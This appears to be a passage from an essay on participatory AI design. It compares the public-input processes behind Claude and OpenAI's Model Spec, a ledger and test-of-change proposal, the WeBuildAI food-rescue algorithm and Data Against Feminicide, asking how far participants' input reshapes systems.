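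| AI-EDI-Space and Street Review | Reported | Partial | Partial | Not specified | Partial |
| WeDesign+ | Reported | Partial | Partial | Reported | Partial |

Only four of the 20 entries are "reported", and none of those is in the last column. Mid-Space collected 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 annotations, but a reader can't use its documents to trace one person's comment to a specific change in the system.

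Mushkani co-wrote papers on three of the four projects, so this is partly a criticism of the author's own record-keeping, which makes it more believable. But four projects that share a field and several researchers can't show how common the problem is. Missing records also don't prove that the developers ignored anyone, since they may have acted on comments without recording which ones.

There is much less evidence for the ledger itself. Mushkani wrote a formal template for the entries and confirmed by computer that sample entries fit it, which shows that a team could fill in the forms. Mushkani does not report any organisation using the ledger over several releases, and plans to interview 8 to 15 purchasing staff, community stewards and developers to learn which parts are realistic.

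### Records and authority

The voucher is the step with real power in the wheelchair example, but it works only if the organisation has agreed to obey it. Mushkani limits a voucher to an "adoption boundary", the part of the operation that the adopting organisation controls. The city could block a new version of its own assistant, but it could not make the supplier repair the underlying model. If the fraud department ignored a voucher, claimants would have only a good record that it had done so.

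Such a record can still help people who do have authority. With a public ledger, Amsterdam's elected council might have learned of the participation council's objection a year before it learned of Smart Check.

Mushkani's main answer to the problem of authority is a template clause for purchase contracts. It requires the supplier to deliver the ledger with every release, including the tests, their results and any vouchers in force, and treats failure to do so as a serious breach. This would give a city some protection when a supplier updates its system. It would also give some protection when the city changes supplier, if the city put the clause in every new contract. But the clause is only a proposal, and a small city may struggle to impose it on a company with millions of other customers.

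The people who keep the ledger can also leave a complaint out, and the hashes that would reveal a rewritten complaint can't detect the omission. Mushkani suggests that stewards countersign changes, or issue a voucher that blocks any release without a linked test. Auditors could also search for contributions more than six months old with no linked change, which would expose requests stuck at the bottom of the backlog.

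For benefit claimants, a detailed ledger could be a threat, because the department that pays them would hold a permanent file of their complaints. Mushkani recognises this danger and recommends pseudonyms, limited access and keeping sensitive material outside the ledger. However, an auditor who can't see the original complaint can't judge whether the test reflects it. Consent also expires, and if the team must delete P12's material after three years, it may lose the record explaining a test it still needs.

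### What a test can't hold in place

Even a well-maintained test protects a community's decision only in the situations it covers. The cleaner's case is easy to store and rerun on later versions, but developers who know the case could add an exception for cleaners and leave waiters with the same problem. The panel would do better to keep some of its cases secret and replace them from time to time.

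When a system generates text or pictures, its test results depend partly on chance. Suppose version two leaves out the wheelchair path in 10% of its pictures, and a version fails the test if any picture lacks the path. With ten pictures, version two would still pass 35% of the time. With 30, it would pass only 4% of the time, but a much better version that leaves out the path in 1% of pictures would fail about a quarter of the time. Somebody has to choose the number of pictures and the pass mark, and these choices can matter as much as the original complaint.

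A moderate difference between two groups of applicants takes far too many cases to check before every release.

A demand like "Don't score us" works poorly as either a test or a backlog item, because no improved version of the system could meet it. A steward could use a voucher to keep the scoring switched off, but the city might then buy a different product under another name. Claimants who object to officials' distrust of them would also find it hard to turn that objection into a test with an input and a pass mark. Mushkani allows human judgment in tests, which helps with judging whether a letter is respectful, for example, but the panel then has to find people to read the letters at every release.

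Credits could make this bias worse. If people earn them when their tests catch faults, they have more reason to write many small tests than to argue about the system's purpose. Mushkani proposes caps and quality checks to prevent people from gaming the credits. An organisation could also pay for each scheduled run of a test, whether or not it finds a fault. This seems fairer, because a test that never fails may be the one developers take most seriously.

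### The public's rules for Claude

Large AI companies have also asked the public what their general-purpose models should do. As with the city's fraud model, we can ask whom each company consulted, what it changed, whether it went back to those people, and whether anyone can still find the result.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on democratic control of technology, ran the first of these exercises, the vote on principles that Suresh and colleagues reviewed. The invitation read, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The organisers chose 1,002 people to match the American adult population by age, gender, income and region, and excluded anyone who had not heard of generative AI (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants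 proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that this kind of training could not put into effect, such as one asking the AI to report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. For each statement, the organisers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72 and narrowly missed the cut-off of about 0.723. This scoring method protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it means that a minority's request succeeds only if most other people like it.

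Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their "constitution", the list of principles that training rewards a model for following. One used the public's list and the other used the company's own, which shared about half its ideas with the public's. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well at language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

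The public's model was an experiment, but one of its principles reached a product. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) reports that the company added a principle from the public process about being understanding of and accessible to disabled people. Most of the other principles stayed the same. One added principle is a small result from 38,252 votes, but an outsider could trace it from the vote to the released model.

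The influence of the 2023 vote is now much harder to trace. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a new approach that generally favours good judgment over strict rules. It lists values for Claude to weigh, including "Protection of vulnerable groups", but does not list disability separately. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and anyone checking whether the 2023 vote still counts would need such rules. Enterprise AI World reports that Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models on the document. The original 1,002 people appear not to have been asked whether the new text still reflected their views.

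Current Claude models may treat disabled people better than the 2023 model did. The principle could now be part of a broader value, and the models' good judgment may protect people in situations that no rule covers. But outsiders can't tell whether the public's vote still has any effect. If Anthropic had turned the principle into a test of change and published the result for each new model, anyone could have checked whether the behaviour lasted, even after the wording changed.

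### OpenAI's returning participants

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people to judge examples instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave.

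People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI points out, the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it might agree with people whatever the Spec said. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants and admits that it may have misread what they wanted. For example, someone who ranked a blunt answer above a cautious one could have liked its tone, its content or its length.

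*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) included a second round, this time to test the criteria for good answers that participants had written in the first. In this round, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Participants ranked the answer that scored better on the criteria higher in a little over 60% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

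About two-thirds of the participants came back, an impressive rate and far better than the dementia app's. But nobody asked them whether the changes to the Spec were the ones they had wanted, and the company still made the decisions about the rules.

CoVal also shows what gets lost when researchers turn opinions into something they can measure. Hitzig and colleagues removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, too subjective or contradictory, such as a request to be neutral and also take one side. They then made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, which they warn often reflects the dominant views. They also released the fuller set with its conflicts intact, so other researchers can see what the shorter version left out.

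OpenAI's changes should be easier to trace than Anthropic's because they are to the wording of a public document, the Spec, and readers can compare its versions. It is harder to connect a new sentence to a participant's ranking or to find out whether later models follow it. OpenAI also describes the Spec as an evolving document, so a sentence that the public influenced has no special protection from later edits.

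### Global Dialogues and tests that outsiders write

The Collective Intelligence Project has gone back to the public most often. It held six Global Dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. The sessions combined surveys with discussion of trade-offs. They seem to have been separate consultations rather than a way for the same people to check on progress, since the organisation planned to introduce panels that follow people over time only in 2026.

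The organisation lists Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among those that used the results to question their assumptions and plan evaluations. It doesn't name any rule or model that changed because of them. A company may well have changed something after reading the findings, but a participant in Nairobi would have no way to find out.

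Its evaluation platform, Weval, is closer to Mushkani's tests of change. In one American project, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the organisation worked with local groups to test how well chatbots answered practical questions. Most models gave generic and irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local details.

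The Collective Intelligence Project reports that such evaluations influenced how companies adjusted and released their models, again without saying which ones. It hopes that by 2027 several governments and AI companies will use the evaluations when deciding whether to release or buy a system. For now, a company can release a model despite a poor result.

A claimants' organisation could use the same approach by writing 50 questions about rent allowances and deadlines, with a guide to good answers. The city could test each new model the supplier offered on these questions. If the new model failed, the city could keep the old one while it revised the prompt. But suppliers also retire old models. If the supplier gave a month's notice and the panel met quarterly, the city might have to choose between a worse assistant and no assistant before the claimants had seen the results. The contract would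 therefore need a notice period longer than the gap between panel meetings.

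## Whether repeated revision changes more than the interface

A stored test protects what claimants have won, but it can also keep a team from adopting a different kind of system. Suppose the claimants' test requires every new model to leave the cleaner with irregular hours unflagged. The city then considers a model that flags people who have claimed too little, so that it can offer them money. The city might well owe the cleaner money, in which case the new model would fail the old test by correctly flagging the cleaner.

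Short cycles can have the same effect without any tests. Each cycle starts from the current version, and the team keeps the changes that people prefer to it. A system can improve this way for years without changing fundamentally. Bødker and Kyng are partly describing this problem when they complain that participatory design has drifted towards small issues. Weekly feedback at the German waterworks, for example, led mostly to smaller changes.

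### The best version of the wrong system

Donald Norman helped originate human-centred design, in which designers study people's needs, build a prototype, test it and repeat. In *Incremental and Radical Innovation* (2014), he and the innovation scholar Roberto Verganti argue that this process is a form of hill climbing, a mathematical procedure for finding a maximum. A blindfolded person trying to reach the top of a hill can feel the ground around them, step to the highest point within reach, and stop when every direction leads down. They will reach a summit, but they can't know whether there is a higher hill elsewhere.

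Norman and Verganti compare design to climbing hills, where height represents the product's quality and each direction represents a design choice. They call climbing the current hill incremental innovation and moving to another hill radical innovation.

The benefit-screening tool can illustrate how a team gets stuck. Suppose the team can change three of its features, and claimants and staff together score each version out of 100. The scores used here are invented.

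| The model looks for | Who follows up | First contact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who claimed too much | Investigators | A demand for documents | 60 (design A) |
| People who claimed too little | Investigators | A demand for documents | 35 |
| People who claimed too much | Benefit advisers | A demand for documents | 45 |
| People who claimed too much | Investigators | An offer of help | 40 |
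| People who claimed too little | Benefit advisers | A demand for documents | 50 |
| People who claimed too little | Investigators | An offer of help | 55 |
| People who claimed too much | Benefit advisers | An offer of help | 30 |
| People who claimed too little | Benefit advisers | An offer of help | 85 (design B) |

Making any one of the three changes to design A lowers its score. If the city changes only the model, for example, people it owes money get a letter that treats them as suspects. Making any two changes also gives a score below 60. All three changes together produce design B, which scores 85. A team that tries one change per cycle and keeps only improvements will never reach design B.

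The team can still improve design A. Clearer letters and a better threshold might raise its score from 60 to 68 over six cycles, and every review would show progress. But B would become harder to choose. Norman and Verganti point out that the first version on a new hill is often worse than the best version on the old one, so a rough draft of B might score only 55. At the review, people would compare that draft with an A scoring 68, and most would sensibly vote for A.

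The team gets stuck because it works on one version and accepts only changes that improve it immediately. The length of the cycle isn't the main cause, since a month is long enough to mock up all three changes at once if somebody asks for them.

Norman and Verganti recommend developing several different prototypes at the same time. In the example, a team that starts from a random design and always makes the best single change ends at B half the time. With three random starts, the chance that at least one ends at B is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%. But real teams don't choose their starting designs at random. For example, a fraud department asked for three ideas would probably suggest three ways to find fraud.

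### How far the hill-climbing argument holds

The evidence for the argument comes mainly from consumer products. Norman looked for a radical innovation from human-centred design and found none. Cars, aeroplanes, electric lighting and Facebook all began without formal research into what people needed. Norman already suspected this answer before starting the search, but hoped to refute it. The evidence is also of little use for judging participatory design in the full sense, because the users in most commercial research answer questions and test prototypes but have no power to decide.

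One of Norman and Verganti's examples suggests that the choice of participants matters as much as the process. Sony and Microsoft studied expert video game players, who wanted better graphics, so the companies built faster processors. Nintendo used cheap motion sensors to make the Wii, a console for people who didn't think of themselves as players. More sessions with the experts would probably have produced even better graphics. Similarly, caseworkers asked to improve a fraud model will ask for fewer false alarms, while someone who gave up on a confusing application form might ask for something the caseworkers have never considered.

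Another example concerns hospital scanners, in which patients have to lie still for a long time. Manufacturers were trying to shorten the scan with more powerful machines, which exposed patients to more radiation. Philips instead changed the surroundings to relax patients. Norman and Verganti stress that this came from years of research with experts from distant fields rather than from quick sessions with users. But anxious patients could surely have pointed out that the room was frightening, so the case doesn't prove that users had nothing to offer.

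John Langrish objected that Norman and Verganti had ignored the evidence from Darwinian evolution, as Norman recounts in *Hill climbing in radical Innovation*. Evolution reaches new forms by small steps, often by putting an existing part to a new use. Feathers, for example, existed before any bird flew. Norman and Verganti rejected the objection, but it applies at least partly to software. A city looking for fraud has to combine records of income and household size, and it could use the same records to find people who have claimed too little. Small steps can therefore bring a team closer to a different kind of system without anyone intending it, though somebody still has to notice the possibility and have permission to pursue it.

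In the Stockholm School of Economics' *Why design must move beyond user-ism*, Verganti still complains that design thinking has become "a machine to refine existing products".

### When cycles expose a wrong aim

Defenders of short cycles can reply that repeated reviews also produce evidence about whether a project has the right aim. If a city has improved its letters six times and claimants still complain that they can't pay their rent, it should be fairly clear that the letters were not the problem.

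The reply holds only if participants are allowed to question the project's aim and the project can be stopped. Hundt and colleagues' gating questions allow the first, and their committee's votes allow the second. An ordinary sprint review guarantees neither, so a claimant who says "you should be looking for people you owe money" may be told that this is outside the scope of the meeting.

When both conditions hold, small steps can lead to the deepest level of change, the decision about whether a system exists. The Amsterdam and Wikimedia projects both advanced through careful tests and ended after people with the power to stop them saw a problem in the next step.

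But stopping a system doesn't produce a better one. When Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, applicants went back to caseworkers who were also biased. In the example, suppose the city's old procedure without a model would score 50. Vetoing design A would take claimants from 60 to 50 if they had misjudged it, though a veto would protect them from a system that they had correctly judged to be worse than the old procedure. Claimants can reach 85 only if somebody proposes design B and has the time to develop it.

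### Voting models at a food charity

In Pittsburgh, participants had a say in how an algorithm would share out donated food. The charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers choose which organisation gets each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. They often chose a convenient one, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread the food more evenly.

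Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but leaves out poorer neighbourhoods. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the charity's stakeholders decide how to balance these concerns. Over a year, they worked with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors.

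In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about pairs of imaginary recipients. A question might compare a pantry ten minutes away that received food last week with one 30 minutes away, in a poorer area, that has had nothing for three months. From the answers, software estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor, such as travel time, poverty and the date of the last donation. A recipient's score for that person is

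score = *w*₁ × travel time + *w*₂ × poverty rate + *w*₃ × weeks since last donation + …

where the weights *w* differ from person to person. The method treats each answer as this score plus some random variation, so it can tolerate a few inconsistent choices.

In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. They later compared two models on 50 new pairs, one based on these rules and one that had learned from their earlier answers, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten of the 15 people who reached this step chose the learned model. The method affected what people seemed to want. One staff member's written rules favoured low-income areas, but her answers to the pairs favoured short journeys and organisations that had waited a long time. She chose the learned model because she thought those factors mattered most in practice.

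For every donation, each person's model ranks all the recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose one model ranks them Shelter, Pantry, School and another ranks them Pantry, School, Shelter. The pantry wins with three points, the shelter gets two and the school one. A recipient that most models rank fairly high can therefore beat one that some models rank first and others rank last.

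Lee and colleagues weighted the votes by asking participants how much influence each group should have. On average, participants gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Once split within each group, these shares gave each staff member's model about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation's model three. Participants favoured the staff because the staff knew the whole operation. That is reasonable, but it gave the most influence to the people whose decisions the algorithm was meant to improve.

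The researchers then ran the combined models on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared the results with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 means equal shares, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
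| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These are large improvements, and the more equal distribution did not require longer journeys. Choosing recipients at random would have been more equal still, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas. The test accounted for opening hours and the kinds of food each organisation accepted. It could not show whether a pantry would have accepted the food that day or whether a volunteer would have taken the job.

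This change went well beyond the interface to the second level of depth, how the system behaves, because the participants' preferences determined who would get the food. But the charity had set the aim and decided to have an algorithm before the participants arrived. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues note this limit in methods based on ranking and voting, where technical experts often fix the options in advance.

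The people who eat the food did not take part either. Staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues thought they knew too little about the deliveries to weigh the interests of donors and volunteers. About 70% of donations were bread or produce. A family with plenty of bread might have wanted different food instead of a fairer share of the same food, and could not have expressed that through any choice of weights.

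The process revealed some mistaken assumptions. Staff had expected volunteers to care mostly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one employee began to question how much travel time mattered. One volunteer thought the algorithm was fair but came to trust the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food.

### What the dispatchers got

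Five years later, dispatchers got a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, published by Food Rescue Hero in July 2024, traces the tool to a partnership with Lee and another researcher. Food Rescue Hero runs the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't accept the food. It then ranks the others higher if they are close to the donor or haven't received anything for a while, but the dispatcher still decides who gets the food.

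Lee's website says that Food Rescue Hero has adopted the WeBuildAI algorithm. The nonprofit's description suggests a looser connection, since it mentions no individual models, votes or weights for different groups. Food Rescue Hero kept the goal of fairer distribution and some of the factors, but apparently not the stakeholder voting.

The released tool looks more like the charity staff's models than the disappointed volunteer's. Two factors move an organisation up the list, distance and time since the last donation, and the staff had weighted these most heavily in 2019. The factors the volunteer cared about are missing. Food Rescue Hero says it left out food insecurity because nobody measures it consistently across all the areas its partners serve, though it would like to add the data later.

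After the release, Food Rescue Hero asked dispatch teams for feedback, and the early revisions refined the interface and streamlined parts of the tool. We would expect this from the hill-climbing argument, because dispatchers are good at noticing that a list is hard to read but have little reason to ask whether a volunteer in another city would have ranked it differently.

The tool still seems to have helped. Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that, for Food Rescue Hero, the organisations in the lowest quarter for donations have since doubled the number they receive. There is no comparison group, and some organisations that had an unusually bad year would have recovered anyway. Doubling can also mean going from one delivery a month to two, although the second delivery matters more to a small pantry than who designed the list.

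Since May 2025, 412 Food Rescue has used a language-model tool to sort volunteers' feedback. *RescueLens* (2025) reports that the tool has analysed more than 1,200 comments and helps organisers see which problems are most pressing. This may get a blocked loading dock fixed sooner, but the comments carry no vote on donations, whereas volunteers' models had 19% of the vote on every donation in the 2019 design.

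### Activists who brought their own question

Data Against Feminicide began with work that activists were already doing. Feminicide is gender-related violence against women that ends in death. Governments across the Americas have passed laws against it without collecting reliable figures, so activists search the news for cases and keep their own records, known as counterdata. According to Ars Electronica's *Honorary Mention* for the project, Isadora Cruxên, Catherine D'Ignazio, Silvana Fumega and Helena Suárez Val founded it to support these activists. Suárez Val had run the monitoring project Feminicidio Uruguay for more than ten years.

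*Human-Centered Computing and Feminicide Counterdata Science* describes how researchers interviewed 21 groups that monitor gender-based violence and developed ideas with activists. Together they built two tools that help activists filter news reports and record cases. The filtering relies on a classifier, a model that estimates whether an article describes a feminicide. In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) wanted feminist and participatory methods to shape the problem from the start. They contrast this with the more common approach of checking an existing system for bias and then trying to reduce it.

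This reaches the third level on the scale of depth, which concerns what the system is for. A police force could use a similar classifier to monitor activists or to count only the cases that fit an official definition, but here it serves the activists' own records. The activists had this purpose before the first version existed, so repeated revision did not produce it. The case shows that people can keep their own purpose while they develop AI, but it does not show that repeated revision helps them find a better one.

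The later work comes closer to that. After five years of collaboration, activists and researchers wanted to know whether AI could also help change how the media report such violence. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news articles together, at first in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and continued the work between meetings. Participants could discuss the categories themselves, whereas commercial data workers usually label items alone, following instructions written by someone else.

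Gao and colleagues could not include every point of view in one dataset. They had to limit how much context to consider and settle for "tactical consensus", meaning enough agreement to proceed. Because the subject was distressing, they also had to balance deeper discussion against the emotional burden on participants.

Starting to build an AI system gave participants a chance to discuss harmful reporting and whether AI should have any role in addressing it, a question they left open. This is the most relevant result, and it gives some support to the view that making something can expose a doubtful aim. The support is early because the dataset is the start of a broader project, and there is no finished reporting tool yet for anyone to reject. The evidence also comes from the researchers' own account of their workshops.

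### What the deeper changes had in common

Several projects can be compared by how deep their changes went and who controlled them. The table gives the deepest change in each.

| Project | Deepest change | Who set the question | Length of the work | Who controlled the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia app | Behaviour: the team removed a memory test | Researchers | About nine months of workshops and trials | Researchers |
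| WeBuildAI | Behaviour: stakeholders balanced need against distance | The charity | A year of design, then five years to a simpler tool | The charity and its software provider |
| Data Against Feminicide | Purpose: AI supports activists' own records | Activists and researchers | More than five years | The project's partners |
| Örebro repair shop | Existence: the union won a halt and designed an alternative | The union | Four years to its formal demands | The State Railways |
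| Smart Check | Existence: the city ended it | The city | About two years | The city |
| Wikipedia summaries | Existence: the Foundation paused the launch | The Wikimedia Foundation | About ten months | The Foundation, which relied on editors' work |

The Wikipedia project was one of the shortest and still reached the deepest level, so time alone doesn't explain the differences. A longer project seems to matter more when people want to build an alternative, as in Örebro, where repair workers needed time to study how the shop ran before they could plan a different way to run it.

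Ownership doesn't fully explain them either, since the Örebro workers never owned the railway's planning system. Ownership matters more for what happens afterwards. Food Rescue Hero could release a tool without the voting models because it controlled the software, and the 2019 participants had no agreement requiring their votes to count. Activists who keep their own records can presumably stop using a classifier without losing the rest of their work.

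The results varied most clearly with who set the question. When an organisation set it, participants got a better version of the system or no system, but when the people affected helped to set it, they got something with a different purpose. Örebro is the only one of these cases in which the same people stopped design A and worked out a design B, which was a way of organising work without the software. There are exceptions outside the table, such as Denver, where officials set the question but residents still changed the answer from consumer classes to credit institutions once the officials understood their mistake.

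These six cases show that deeper change is possible but not how often it happens, because they are few and most of the accounts come from people who worked on the projects and chose to write about them. In Delgado and colleagues' review, which gives a better idea of frequency, only a tenth of the projects let participants help shape the system's purpose. This doesn't show that short cycles cause shallow change, because most of the projects met participants only once and so had no repeated revision to judge.

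To give design B a fair chance, a city could pay a claimants' organisation to develop it alongside design A. The organisation would need its own adviser and enough cycles to get past a rough first draft before anyone compared the two. AI coding tools could make the second prototype cheap, but the city would still have to pay to obtain the missing records of people who claimed too little.
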